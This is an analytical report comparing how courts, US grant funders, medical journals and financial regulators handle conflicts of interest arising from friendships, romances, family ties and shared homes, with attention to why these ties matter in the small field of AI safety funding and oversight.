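# Recusal and disclosure rules for personal relationships in AI oversight and funding

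## Conflicts of interest that come from personal relationships

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest or tie could improperly influence an official judgement, whether or not it does. Judges, grant reviewers, journal editors and financial regulators have long worked under rules for such conflicts. Rule-writers find money easier to handle than personal ties, meaning friendships, romantic, sexual or family relationships, and shared homes. Personal ties now matter in artificial intelligence too, because the people who fund, govern and test AI developers are sometimes friends, partners, spouses or housemates of the people they judge.

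### Risk, bias and appearance

The usual definition of a conflict of interest involves a primary interest that someone's role obliges them to serve, such as answering a research question honestly, and a secondary interest, such as income or a friend's success. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, define a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of the secondary interest unduly influencing judgement about the primary one. The secondary interest is not wrong in itself, and it may be harmless in another task. In their example, a surgeon who owns stock in a maker of hip prostheses has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip osteoarthritis, but not when reviewing a paper on diabetic foot ulcers.

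Suppose a driving examiner has to test her oldest friend's son. Her duty is to pass people who drive safely and fail the rest. Her secondary interest is the friendship, which a fail might strain. This creates potential bias before the test begins, and potential bias is all a conflict of interest requires. Actual bias occurs only if the friendship changes her marking. She might overlook a missed mirror check that would have failed a stranger, or mark him too harshly to prove to herself that she is fair. The appearance of bias depends on what other people can see. If a candidate who failed that morning sees the examiner hug the boy's mother in the car park and then hears that the boy passed, that candidate may doubt the result even if the boy drove perfectly. The mark sheet will not settle that doubt, because the candidate does not trust the examiner's marking.

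A conflict of interest and the appearance of one can each occur without the other. If the examiner was only comforting a nervous parent she had never met, she appeared to have a conflict but didn't. A real friendship creates a conflict even if nobody ever learns of it. AIS (2026), the scholarly Association for Information Systems, draws this distinction in a report on its field's journals. It also locates a conflict "in someone's mind" and therefore considers conflicts hard to measure. The medical definition, which locates the conflict in the circumstances, seems more useful for writing rules, because an outsider can find out that the examiner has known the mother for thirty years, but nobody can find out what the examiner was thinking at the junction.

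Many rules therefore use an appearance standard, which tests whether an informed, reasonable outsider would doubt the person's impartiality. Under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, federal judges must step aside from any proceeding in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), a federal employee must consider how the situation would look to a reasonable person "with knowledge of the relevant facts". That qualification protects employees from suspicions based on only some of the facts. The Office also makes an employee's reputation for honesty and integrity irrelevant to the decision. This can sound harsh, but it also means that a finding against an employee is not a judgment of their character. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues likewise treat a conflict as a risk factor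 that warrants scrutiny and does not imply wrongdoing, though they concede that many researchers dislike the label.

### How a friend differs from a shareholding

Rules can set a threshold for financial interests because money is easy to measure. At the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a scientist who reviews grant applications has a conflict if the applicant's institution pays that scientist more than $10,000 a year. For "any other interest", HHS gives no figure and asks only whether the interest is likely to bias the review. It is hard to see what figure HHS could set for an interest such as a close friendship.

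Payments also leave records that others can check, which is how researchers found that 57% of US physicians received at least one payment from industry between 2013 and 2022. There is no register of friendships, so outsiders know mostly what people choose to report. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones. They suggest either that non-financial interests are rarer or that researchers under-report them. Part of the gap is probably due to journals not asking, since in studies from 2016 to 2021 only around half of medical journals required authors to disclose non-financial interests.

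A shareholding ends on the day of the sale, but a friendship can fade with no clear end date, and two colleagues can become a couple halfway through an assessment. Rule-writers deal with past relationships by setting a look-back period, the time after a relationship ends during which the rule still treats it as a conflict. HHS uses three years for research collaborators, mentors and students. New relationships are harder to handle because they can make a complete declaration out of date within months.

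Questions about romantic relationships also intrude on privacy more than questions about shares do, because they may force someone to reveal a sexual orientation or an affair. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues warn that forcing people to disclose sensitive information can backfire by causing non-compliance, stigma or a reluctance to take part.

Personal ties can also make a person hostile. A consulting fee normally biases its recipient in favour of whoever pays it, but a bitter divorce or a quarrel between former housemates may bias someone against the other person. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, which medical journals use as guidance, lists "personal relationships or rivalries" together. Federal judges must step aside for personal bias or prejudice "concerning a party", a phrase broad enough to cover dislike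 as well as affection.

Selling shares can remove a financial conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove a conflict that comes from the marriage itself. A federal judge who learns, after putting substantial time into a case, that a spouse owns stock in one of the parties may in some circumstances stay on if the spouse sells it. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that getting rid of his wife's equity in the AI company she led would not much change his conflict, because he would still be "married to the President of a company, equity or no".

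Personal ties are much less open than intellectual commitments to the objection that non-financial interests cannot create conflicts of interest. Some scholars raise this objection because everyone has convictions, colleagues and a career, and a label that fits everyone cannot help decide who should be recused. The objection has real force against intellectual commitments, since every competent reviewer has them. But a marriage or a shared lease is an objective fact, and it is usually possible to find someone else who has no such tie. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues call personal interests "in some sense" the most objectively defined of the non-financial kinds. They also caution that the evidence on how much any of these interests sways decisions is thin and comes mainly from a small number of observational studies.

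### Four institutions with rules

Parties in US federal court have little say in which judge decides their case. The main recusal rule for these judges is 28 U.S.C. 455. Congress reorganised the section in 1974 and widened the grounds for recusal. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2016) described the resulting section as having two parts: a catch-all for cases where a judge's impartiality is in reasonable doubt, and a set of specific circumstances, including certain family ties.

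The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, fund medical research and ask panels made up mostly of outside scientists to rate other scientists' applications. The rule for these reviews, 42 C.F.R. part 52h, separates a "real" conflict of interest from the appearance of one. A conflict is "real" if an interest is likely to bias the review, even if nobody has shown bias. Officials assume, without requiring proof of friendship, that members of a panel that meets regularly have relationships with one another, and they send a member's own application to a different panel (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025).

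Journal editors decide which manuscripts to publish, with help from outside reviewers who may be the authors' collaborators or competitors. The main rules for editors and reviewers are professional guidance. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose their relationships. In its January update, ICMJE (2026) announced changes to the part on conflicts that concerned sponsor agreements and academic freedom, not personal ties. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) publishes guidelines for peer reviewers in every discipline. Their *Competing Interests* section lists personal interests alongside financial, intellectual, professional, political and religious ones.

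Staff at US financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigate firms and review their filings, and some of them used to work for those firms. Staff follow 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, which the Office of Government Ethics wrote for the whole executive branch. The rule applies to matters with identifiable parties, such as an investigation or a contract, so an official drafting a safety law for all employers may continue even if the law will cost a spouse's employer money. In one of the Office's examples, a new SEC employee has just left a brokerage house that the SEC is investigating for insider trading. The agency may well have to keep the employee off that investigation, but it might allow work on one of the firm's routine filings.

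### The six steps of a rule

These institutions differ a good deal, but a rule has to get through the same six steps in each before it does any good.

1. Someone spots the tie. Rule-writers can name a tie in advance, which makes it a covered relationship, one that triggers a duty without a case-by-case judgement. Or they can leave people to notice it under a general test. The Office of Government Ethics does both: a lifelong best friend is not on its list, but the general test can still reach one.

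2. The person reports it. Disclosure means telling someone with a stake or authority that the tie exists. The examiner might tell only her manager, a judge might tell the parties on the record, and an author might tell every reader in a printed statement.

3. Someone rules on it. Often the conflicted person takes the first decision, as federal judges and employees do, though an agency official can overrule the employee in either direction. The outcome may be a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a known conflict, given by the affected parties or by an authorised official. Judges may accept one from the parties only where the sole ground is appearance, and only after full disclosure on the record. For federal employees an official weighs the government's interest in having that person do the work against the doubts a reasonable person would have.

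4. The person withdraws, wholly or in part. Recusal is withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict; disqualification is removal by a rule or by someone else's ruling. How much the person gives up varies. At Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, people who co-wrote a study may not help to assess that study but may work on other parts of the review.

5. Someone else takes over. Driving examiners can swap lists. A tax auditor whose child joins the company under audit, when the audit is nearly finished and nobody else knows the file, is harder to replace, and the Office of Government Ethics accepts that an agency might let that auditor finish.

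6. Someone detects breaches and punishes them. ICMJE treats purposeful failure to report a relationship that a journal's form asks about as misconduct. AIS proposes penalties that run from a warning to retraction of the paper and a message to the author's employer. Detection lags behind. AIS found that manuscript systems mostly lack automatic checks, even for an editor who receives a paper by someone currently handling that editor's own submission to the same journal.

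Personal ties mainly complicate the second step, disclosure, and the sixth, looking for breaches. If an official doesn't disclose a friendship, the ruling, the withdrawal and the replacement may never happen, and whoever looks for breaches has little to search, whereas an undisclosed shareholding may still appear in a record. HHS acknowledges this problem when it describes its system as relying on each reviewer's professionalism to identify conflicts.

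### Why the problem is sharp in AI safety

AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, has few large funders and a small pool of experts, and the same people often hold several roles. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, while the next largest funder gave $60 million. An applicant whose champion at Coefficient Giving steps aside therefore has no second funder of that size to try, whereas a litigant whose judge steps aside gets another judge with the same powers. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Lewars, who advises donors for a living and declares that interest, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think. Coefficient Giving also supports organisations that measure AI. Epoch AI's *Funders*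 page records $22.7 million from it in October 2026 alone. People also move between funders and the organisations working on AI. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Karnofsky, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), planned to work on safety standards for AI laboratories alongside ARC, a research group that evaluated AI models. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have "close personal ties" to the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and it asks grant investigators to list romantic partners and close friends where these relationships might overlap with their grants. It adds that such connections can give staff useful context, which is true, and a flat ban would sacrifice that context. AIS, writing about its own small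 field, expects some risk to remain because the editor with special expertise may also be the one with the conflict, but it still declines to call that risk acceptable.

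## Which friendships, romances and shared homes count

People are more likely to spot a personal tie if the rule names it. Courts, funders and financial regulators all name spouses and close relatives, but they differ on unmarried partners, housemates and friends. Journals leave the decision about which ties count almost entirely to the person filling in the form.

The table below compares six sets of rules. Federal judges follow their recusal statute and a code of conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' body, drafts a Model Code that states adapt for their own judges, and its ethics committee issues opinions on how to interpret it. The table also covers two funders, NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's research outside medicine. "Automatic" means that the person must withdraw unless someone grants a waiver. "Disclosure"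 means that the person must report the tie before anyone decides what to do about it. "Case by case" means that someone must judge whether the particular tie is close enough to matter. "Silence" means that the rules neither name the tie nor use a phrase, such as "personal relationship", that plainly covers it, though a general test of impartiality may still apply.

| Tie to the person under judgement | Federal judges | State judges (ABA model) | NIH outside reviewers | NSF panellists | Journals (ICMJE) | Staff of US financial regulators |
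|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic if the spouse could gain money | Automatic if the spouse could gain money, otherwise disclosure | Disclosure | Automatic if the spouse could gain money, otherwise case by case |
| Unmarried partner | Case by case if living together, otherwise silence | Automatic | As for a spouse if a domestic partner, otherwise case by case | Disclosure | Disclosure | Case by case if living together, otherwise silence |
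| Former partner | Silence | Disclosure for an amicable ex-spouse | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Silence |
| Housemate | Silence | Silence | Case by case | Disclosure | Case by case | Case by case |
| Close friend | Silence | Case by case | Case by case | Disclosure | Disclosure | Silence |
| Casual friend | Silence | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Silence |
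| Personal enemy | Automatic if the judge is biased | Automatic if the judge is biased | Case by case | Case by case | Disclosure | Silence |

The journals column takes some interpretation, since ICMJE refers only to "personal relationships or rivalries". Its disclosure form is no more specific. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues counted 12 items about money on it and one for all "other financial or non-financial interests", with no list of which non-financial interests belong there. An author who used to live with the journal's editor has to guess whether to disclose that. The guess has greater consequences for reviewers, because most journals require them to withdraw if they have any conflict.

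### Relatives and partners

The recusal rules for federal judges cover the widest range of relatives. The U.S. Code includes anyone within the "third degree of relationship", which lawyers count in steps from the judge up to the common ancestor and down to the relative. A sister is two steps away (up to a parent, down to her), and an aunt is three. A first cousin is four steps away, so the rules don't include cousins. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* lists the relatives covered, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren, including nieces, nephews, half-siblings and most step-relatives.

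The list also covers the same relatives of the judge's spouse, and the husbands and wives of all these people. A judge must withdraw if any of them is a party, is an officer, director or trustee of a party, acts as a lawyer in the case, is likely to be an important witness, or has an interest that the outcome could substantially affect. For example, a judge must withdraw if the husband of his wife's aunt is a lawyer in the case, even if the two men have met only once.

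The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.11* uses the same degrees of kinship and adds domestic partners throughout. It is more lenient in letting the parties waive any ground except the judge's own bias or prejudice. In principle, they could agree to keep a judge whose wife represents one of them, which federal litigants cannot do.

NIH's list is much shorter. For outside reviewers, NIH (2014) defines a close relative as a parent, spouse, domestic partner, son or daughter, and it uses the same definition for grant applications. The list omits siblings, so a reviewer whose sister applies for money has to rely on the general test, whereas a federal judge would have to leave a case involving a great-grandfather. One possible reason is that NIH uses the definition mainly to decide whose financial interests create a conflict for the reviewer, and many people know little about what their siblings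 earn from consulting.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, federal employees, including staff at the financial regulators, have a covered relationship with any member of their household and any relative with whom they have "a close personal relationship". Unlike the judges' list, which goes by kinship, this rule includes a favourite cousin but not an estranged brother. Closeness is probably a better guide than kinship to who might sway someone, but it is harder to check because official records don't show it.

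A relationship on that list also has less effect than one on the judges' list. It only triggers the reasonable-person test, and an employee who fails that test may still take part if the agency authorises it. But criminal law treats a spouse's financial interests as the employee's own, however the situation would look to a reasonable person.

Lists of relationships written with marriage in mind do not cover unmarried partners well. The federal recusal statute does not mention them. The commentary to the judges' code of conduct partly fills this gap by asking judges to apply the considerations for a spouse to anyone with whom they maintain "both a household and an intimate relationship". Delaware Courts define a domestic partner by the same two conditions. A couple who have been together for six years but keep separate flats meet only the condition of an intimate relationship.

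The ABA's ethics committee addressed judges' romantic relationships in Formal Opinion 488, issued in September 2019. According to The Law for Lawyers Today, a legal ethics blog, the committee concluded that judges must step aside if they are romantically involved with a lawyer or party, or would like to be. It makes sense to include judges who only want a relationship, because an infatuated judge may be less impartial than a happily married one. But only the judge can know about such a wish, so this part of the opinion depends on the judge's honesty.

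### How close a friend has to be

Opinion 488 mostly concerns friendship, which the Model Code does not address. The committee sorted a judge's relationships outside the family into three classes. One class, acquaintances, covers people who belong to the same gym, congregation or civic club as the judge, or who once worked on a case with the judge. A judge does not have to withdraw because of an acquaintance or disclose the relationship to the parties.

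Friends range from someone the judge occasionally meets for a meal to someone who joins family holidays. The judge must step aside only if the friendship is "so tight" that people might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The committee called this a matter of degree and did not set a threshold.

Close personal relationships go beyond friendship or differ from it in kind. Apart from romances, the committee's examples were amicable ex-spouses and a child's parent and godparent. The judge must at least disclose these relationships and may have to withdraw, depending on the circumstances. Oddly, under these categories a judge must tell the parties that a lawyer is her son's godfather but has no fixed duty to mention a lawyer she goes sailing with every summer.

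A former member of Minnesota's Board on Judicial Standards, writing in Minnesota Lawyer (2020), objected that the committee had treated friendships with lawyers and friendships with parties alike. Judges know many lawyers but, at least in cities, rarely know the litigants, and lawyers are used to arguing against their friends. The writer also thought that a judge whose relationship with a party goes beyond friendship should ordinarily withdraw, whereas the committee had left the judge free to stay on over a party's objection. A grant applicant resembles a party much more than a lawyer, because the decision determines the applicant's own future, so judges' relaxed attitude towards lawyer friends is a poor model for grantmakers.

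New York gives its judges more to work with. In New York Courts' *Opinion 11-125* (2011), the state's advisory committee on judicial ethics pulled together its earlier advice into a graded scheme:

- An acquaintance is someone the judge runs into, at bar meetings or at their children's school events. Generally neither of them arranges to see the other. The judge has no duty to disclose or withdraw.
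- With a close social relationship, the judge must disclose it in writing or on the record, and then decides whether to stay if a party objects.
- With a close personal relationship, the judge must withdraw unless the parties agree to waive the conflict.

The judge classifies a relationship by considering how often and in what setting the two people meet, whether their families mix, whether they have financial or political ties, and whether they share confidences. In one of the committee's examples of a close social relationship, the judge's children had been in the lawyer's wedding party, and the two couples dined together once a year. In an example of a close personal relationship, the lawyer drove to the judge's house once or twice a month so that they could walk their dogs together. The two also went to restaurants and the beach, and the lawyer had driven the judge to campaign events.

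These examples are more useful than any definition of friendship, but the line is still hard to find. In the same opinion, the committee reclassified a judge's relationship with a lawyer from close social to close personal. The lawyer had known the judge since childhood, had been the judge's law partner and was godparent to the judge's child. The committee also reclassified a relationship that the state's disciplinary commission had called close social. If experienced committees disagree about such cases, a judge deciding alone will sometimes get them wrong, and the consequences can be serious. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct confirmed the removal of a judge who had sat on the cases of close friends, including an officer with whom the judge had once ridden across the country by motorcycle.

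Florida's courts start from the opposite presumption, and have long held that friendship alone does not disqualify a judge. In 1956 the state's supreme court rejected as insufficient a challenge to three of its justices over their friendship with the governor, who was a party to the case. In 2018 the court extended this rule to Facebook friends, by a vote of four to three according to Hinshaw's *In Florida, Facebook Friendship Alone Is Insufficient to Disqualify Judge* (2018). The majority reasoned that friendship lies on "a broad spectrum", so one cannot tell from the word alone how close two people are, and can tell even less from a Facebook friendship. Some users have thousands of Facebook friends, cannot remember them all, and accepted many because the site's software suggested them.

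That seems right about Facebook. It is less convincing about ordinary friendship, because the litigant must show how close the judge and the lawyer are, and is the least likely of the three to know. A Wisconsin case also suggests that timing can matter more than the medium. An appeals court there declined to treat every online friendship as disqualifying, but disqualified a judge who had accepted a friend request from a parent in a custody dispute while that parent's motion was pending.

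Critics have long complained that nobody defines "friend". Miller, in *Judicial Recusal and Disqualification*, argues for a rule under which friendship always disqualifies a judge and acquaintance does not. That rule needs a definition of friendship, which Miller looks for in Plato's dialogue on the subject and in dictionaries. The Florida majority also consulted dictionaries, but concluded that the word is too broad to base a rule on.

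Under the Swedish Research Council's guidelines, which Stockholm University reproduces, a disqualifying conflict typically exists where there is "evident friendship, enmity or difference of opinion". The word "evident" is useful because it lets the Council rely on what colleagues can see instead of inquiring into anyone's feelings. "Difference of opinion" is too broad, since a literal reading would disqualify many competent reviewers in a field with active disputes.

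NSF's rule for panellists is close to the Swedish position. On its January 2026 form, NSF tells them to stop work at once and contact their programme officer if a proposal involves someone with whom they have a relationship, "e.g. close personal friendship", that would lead them or a reasonable person to question their impartiality. The officer then decides what happens. But in NSF's list for reviewers in general, *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* (2024), the examples of a "personal relationship" are close relatives, collaborators, and former doctoral students and advisers. A reviewer who reads only that list could easily conclude that friends don't count.

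NIH's rules don't explicitly mention friends either. Its current guidance refers to a "professional or personal relationship" that could affect a reviewer's impartiality or appear to do so. Under the underlying regulation, an apparent conflict of interest arises when the reviewer, a close relative or a professional associate has an interest in the proposal. Friends aren't on that list, so a friendship counts only if it qualifies as the reviewer's own interest.

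Hostility gets less attention than friendship, and courts handle it differently. The ABA extends the federal rule on personal bias to cover bias about a party's lawyer. Both rules depend on the judge's actual state of mind, whereas the rules on relatives depend only on how people are related. A judge who detests a litigant but believes this makes no difference can therefore hear the case in good conscience, unless the hostility requires recusal under the general test of appearances. NSF (2017) was more explicit in training slides for its reviewers, asking about "close personal friendship or strong professional rivalry". Its 2026 panel form still lists friendship but gives no example of hostility.

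### What the medical reviews agree on

Medical researchers have argued about friendships and rivalries for years, usually as part of a larger dispute over non-financial conflicts of interest. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, screened 621 articles and kept 206 that discussed such conflicts in research or publishing. Of these, 96% accepted that non-financial interests can create genuine conflicts of interest, and about three quarters of that 96% also supported managing them.

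The 150 articles that called for management differed on how to do it. Of these, 55% discussed measures beyond disclosure, 27% relied on disclosure alone or mainly, and 17% made no specific recommendation. Some warned against disclosure because it invades privacy or because it can work as a "conflict confessional", in which people admit a bias and everyone then forgives it.

The 96% figure measures opinion among people who joined the debate, and is not evidence that friendships distort decisions. Nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and people who don't think a problem exists seldom write about it. Bauer and colleagues also counted political views, religious beliefs and career ambitions alongside personal relationships.

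Most of the articles that proposed a cut-off used some version of a reasonable-person test. An interest deserves attention if it might make a reasonable person doubt the work, or if the researcher would be embarrassed if it came out after publication. One article suggested declaring only interests that are pertinent, substantial and immutable. That sensibly limits declarations of religious belief, but it would work badly for personal ties, because friendships aren't immutable, and even one that ended last month may still matter.

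Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues, reviewing the field a year later, also found little consensus on which interests people should disclose or how institutions should handle them. They want ICMJE to revise its form to specify which types of non-financial interest to report, and they want journals to say which interests require disclosure, which require withdrawal and which require no action. They also want researchers to find out which kinds of interest actually influence decisions, so that journals can ignore the trivial ones. Until that research is done, anyone drafting a list of covered friendships will have to rely largely on their own judgement.

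### A lease, a break-up and a best friend

If two people answer the same advertisement, sign a joint lease and barely speak, and one of them later has to judge the other's work, none of the tests for friendship applies. The ABA's rules for judges don't cover them either, because a household member has to belong to the judge's family and a domestic partner has to be an intimate one.

Financial regulators do better here because their staff have a covered relationship with any member of their household, which on a natural reading includes a flatmate. The same wording applies to federal scientists who sit on NIH panels. A federal scientist must therefore treat a flatmate's proposal as a potential conflict, while a professor on the same panel who is not a federal employee is not covered by any list that includes flatmates.

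NSF covers housemates indirectly. Its 2026 panel form lists a housemate's employer, prospective employer, university and business, along with any organisation in which the housemate owns securities. It does not list the housemate among the individuals who create a conflict, although the 2017 slides did. A housemate who applies through a university would still trigger the rule, because the form covers the university. Rural Development, a lending arm of the US Department of Agriculture, has the most explicit rule. Its part of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "close personal association" as a social relationship between unrelated people who live in the same household.

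There are good reasons to cover housemates who are neither friends nor partners. If one loses a grant, the other may have to pay the whole rent. Housemates also overhear calls and see papers, and the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 494* raises that risk to confidentiality when it considers opposing lawyers who live together. It also observes that more people now live in households that "do not correspond to traditional categories". A shared address is far easier to establish than a friendship, so housemates are one of the simplest groups to add to a rule.

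A romance that ended 13 months ago is harder, because the look-back periods in these rules nearly all concern work. NSF counts a former employer, or an institution that paid an honorarium, for 12 months, a co-editor for 24 months and a co-author for 48. NIH counts scientific collaborators for three years. Staff at financial regulators have a covered relationship with anyone they used to work for, which lasts one year. The Swedish Research Council advises against handling an application from anyone who was a co-author in the past five years. Both NSF and the Swedish Research Council treat the tie between a doctoral student and a supervisor as permanent.

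None of these bodies sets a period for a former partner. An NSF panellist who wrote a paper with the applicant 13 months ago has a listed conflict, but one who broke up with the applicant 13 months ago has to judge whether the relationship would still make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. Borrowing a period from the professional rules would not settle much, because those periods differ. The conflict would last one year if a romance were treated like a job, and three years if it were treated like a scientific collaboration at NIH.

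The ABA's committee set no time limit for ex-spouses, so a judge should disclose an amicable relationship with one however long ago the marriage ended. In New York Courts' *Opinion 26-30* (2026), a judge asked about a lawyer who had been a close social friend for about two years but with whom the judge now exchanged only birthday messages and the like. New York's committee declined to set a waiting period and advised the judge to assess the relationship as it stands today. It had taken the same approach to a former law partner and childhood friend with whom a judge had not been on speaking terms for years.

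This works well when people drift apart, and it lets a judge take account of a relationship that has resumed. It works less well after a break-up. Thirteen months later, two former partners may be friendly, bitter or hoping to reconcile, and the one making the decision may struggle to tell which of these feelings is influencing it. A fixed period would be crude, but other people could check whether it had passed. New York uses one in a narrow case, requiring a judge who attends a lawyer's wedding as a social guest to disclose the fact for two years afterwards.

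A best friend of 20 years is the easiest of the three cases in Sweden, where the friendship would typically be disqualifying. At NSF, the panellist must stop reviewing and report the friendship. In New York, the outcome depends on what the two friends do together, because the committee does not list the length of a friendship among its factors. The judge who prompted the 2011 opinion had become friends with several lawyers before working with them, and had stopped working with them more than a decade earlier. The committee still classed those friendships as "close social", so the judge had to disclose them but could still hear the case. Friends of 20 years who holiday together and confide in each other would fall in the stricter class.

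Elsewhere, the rules do not list best friends. A federal judge, an SEC investigator and an NIH reviewer would each have to assess the friendship under a general test, and each would usually be the first person to apply it. The judge may well withdraw, because a reasonable outsider would almost certainly wonder about the judge's impartiality. But the statute, which requires a judge to withdraw when an aunt's husband is involved in the case, leaves the judge to decide how a best friend's involvement would look. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in AI safety, has tried numeric thresholds to make ties such as close friendship easier to identify.

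## How relationships are disclosed, and what disclosure does to decisions

Judges tell the parties about their personal ties, while grant reviewers tell the official who runs their panel, journal reviewers tell an editor, and regulators' staff tell their agency. As a result, the people with the most at stake learn very different amounts about these ties. A litigant may hear in open court that the judge is dating a lawyer from the other side's office, whereas NIH will not confirm to an applicant that a particular reviewer had a conflict.

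### A judge's statement to the parties

When a case arrives, the judge reads the names of the parties and lawyers, without filling in a questionnaire about friends. If the judge knows one of them, they describe the relationship on the record, meaning in the transcript or the case file, where an appeal court can later find it.

Judges may have to disclose a relationship even when it does not require them to withdraw. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.11 Disqualification* (2015), which adapts the ABA's model rule, judges should disclose whatever the parties might reasonably think relevant to a motion for disqualification, even if the judge sees no basis for one. In a September 2025 opinion reproduced by FindLaw (2025), an Oklahoma ethics committee concluded that a judge whose wife was a company's chief executive must disclose this in every case involving the company,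 whether or not anyone has asked him to withdraw. The committee would not say whether he also had to withdraw, because it considered that a legal question. A 1989 opinion listed among Michigan Courts' *Ethics Opinions* requires judges who are living with or dating a lawyer in the case to tell the parties.

Some judges disclose a relationship because they want the parties' permission to stay on the case. Federal judges must let the parties and their lawyers confer without them, and everyone must agree in writing or on the record. Massachusetts also keeps court staff out of the discussion. These precautions make sense because a lawyer who has to appear before the same judge next month will not want to look distrustful. Some pressure remains, since the judge still learns whether everyone agreed.

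ABA Opinion 488, on judges' friendships, also calls for reasons: according to McGuireWoods's summary, a judge with a close personal relationship should explain on the record why he or she is staying on the case or withdrawing. An appeal court can examine those reasons, but it can do little with a bare statement that the judge feels able to be fair.

### Lawyers who know about a judge's conflict

Parties to a case can't object to a judge's ties if they don't know about them. On 8 April 2026 the ABA's ethics committee tried to address part of this problem in Formal Opinion 522, which concluded that a lawyer with information likely to require a judge's disqualification must disclose it if the judge doesn't. The committee based this duty on Model Rule 8.4(d), which forbids lawyers to engage in conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice".

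Accounts of the opinion differ on how much the lawyer has to know. ABA Journal's *When should counsels disclose judges' conflicts?* describes the duty as covering what a lawyer "knows or should know". Spahn, a lawyer who summarises ethics opinions, quotes narrower wording that covers only information "that the lawyer knows is reasonably likely" to oblige the judge to withdraw. Under the narrower wording, a lawyer who has only heard a rumour that the judge is seeing opposing counsel does not have to report it.

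A lawyer who does know normally tells the judge and notifies opposing counsel, though it is sometimes better to tell the chief judge or a court administrator instead of the judge. If the judge's failure to withdraw is deliberate and raises serious doubt about fitness for office, the lawyer may also have to report misconduct, according to *ABA Formal Opinion 522* (Stevenson, 2026).

Client confidentiality greatly limits this duty. If the information relates to the lawyer's work for a client, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent to disclose it, unless an exception applies. Abusive Discretion (2026), a legal blog, describes one of the committee's examples, in which a client tells a lawyer about a large donation the client made to the judge's election campaign, and no public record shows the gift. A client who hopes for the judge's gratitude has no reason to consent, and neither does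 a client who mentions that he and the judge share a holiday house.

The committee's four examples concern a past job, campaign money, a spouse's law firm, and a lawyer's business relationship with a member of the judge's family. None concerns a friendship or an affair, though the general wording is broad enough to cover both. A lawyer who knows about a friendship would also have to judge how close it is, and New York's ethics bodies have disagreed about that even when they knew the facts.

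States don't have to follow the ABA. The agency that disciplines lawyers in Illinois found no blanket duty for lawyers to disclose that they are related to the judge (ARDC, 2026). A lawyer may still have to tell opposing counsel if the lawyer knows that the relationship would require the judge to withdraw.

The most useful idea in Opinion 522 is that someone other than the conflicted person has to disclose the relationship. A grant panel has no opposing counsel to do this, but applicants know which reviewers are their friends, so a funder could ask applicants as well as reviewers.

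### Grant reviewers' forms

NIH reviewers disclose conflicts once they can see which applications their panel will judge. NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification* sets out the procedure for reviewers from outside government:

1. The reviewer opens a form on which the software lists any applications it has already flagged as possible conflicts.
2. The reviewer chooses between two statements: no conflict with any application, or a conflict with particular ones. A reviewer with a conflict gives the application's number and lead investigator, but does not have to describe the conflict.
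3. If the reviewer claims to have no conflicts despite a flag, a warning appears. The reviewer can go back or certify anyway.
4. The software adds an electronic signature with the date and time. Until then the reviewer cannot submit scores or read anyone else's critique.
5. A reviewer who discovers another conflict before the meeting signs again, and the software keeps a history of the changes.

After the meeting, NIH reviewers sign a second form to confirm that they were not present while the panel discussed applications on which they had a conflict, according to NIH's *Post Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*. FFAR, an American funder of agricultural research, also has its reviewers sign one form before the review and another after it. Under FFAR's *Reviewer Conflict of Interest Policies*, the first form covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

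Locking reviewers out until they sign is good design because nobody can forget the form and keep working. The second signature is probably less useful, since it relies on the same person's word.

The scientific review officer, the NIH official who runs the panel, decides what to do about each conflict. Reviewers who are unsure can talk to that officer, so they can explain a delicate friendship in conversation rather than on a form. One piece of NIH guidance for outside reviewers tells them to contact the officer if a spouse, family member or "close personal friend" is on an application. The regulation and NIH's current web page don't mention friends.

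### What software can match

OpenReview, the website that runs peer review for many machine learning conferences, compares authors' and reviewers' profiles before organisers assign papers. It checks for shared employers, shared email domains and joint papers. Users can also add advisers and other relations themselves, so a friendship affects the matching only if one of the friends adds it.

Matching of this kind works well for ties that people forget, such as a minor co-author from three years ago. Comparing CVs won't reveal that someone is dating an author, which they are unlikely to forget but may choose not to mention. A conference could search social media for friendships, but this would be intrusive, and the Florida judges' observations about Facebook suggest that it would also flag many people who barely know each other.

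### What journals ask

Under ICMJE's guidance, which DergiPark's *Conflicts of Interest* reproduces, editors should ask reviewers about conflicts when inviting them to review. This works less well at journals that hide authors' names from reviewers, because a reviewer can't declare a friendship with an author they can't identify. The editor has to know about the friendship already.

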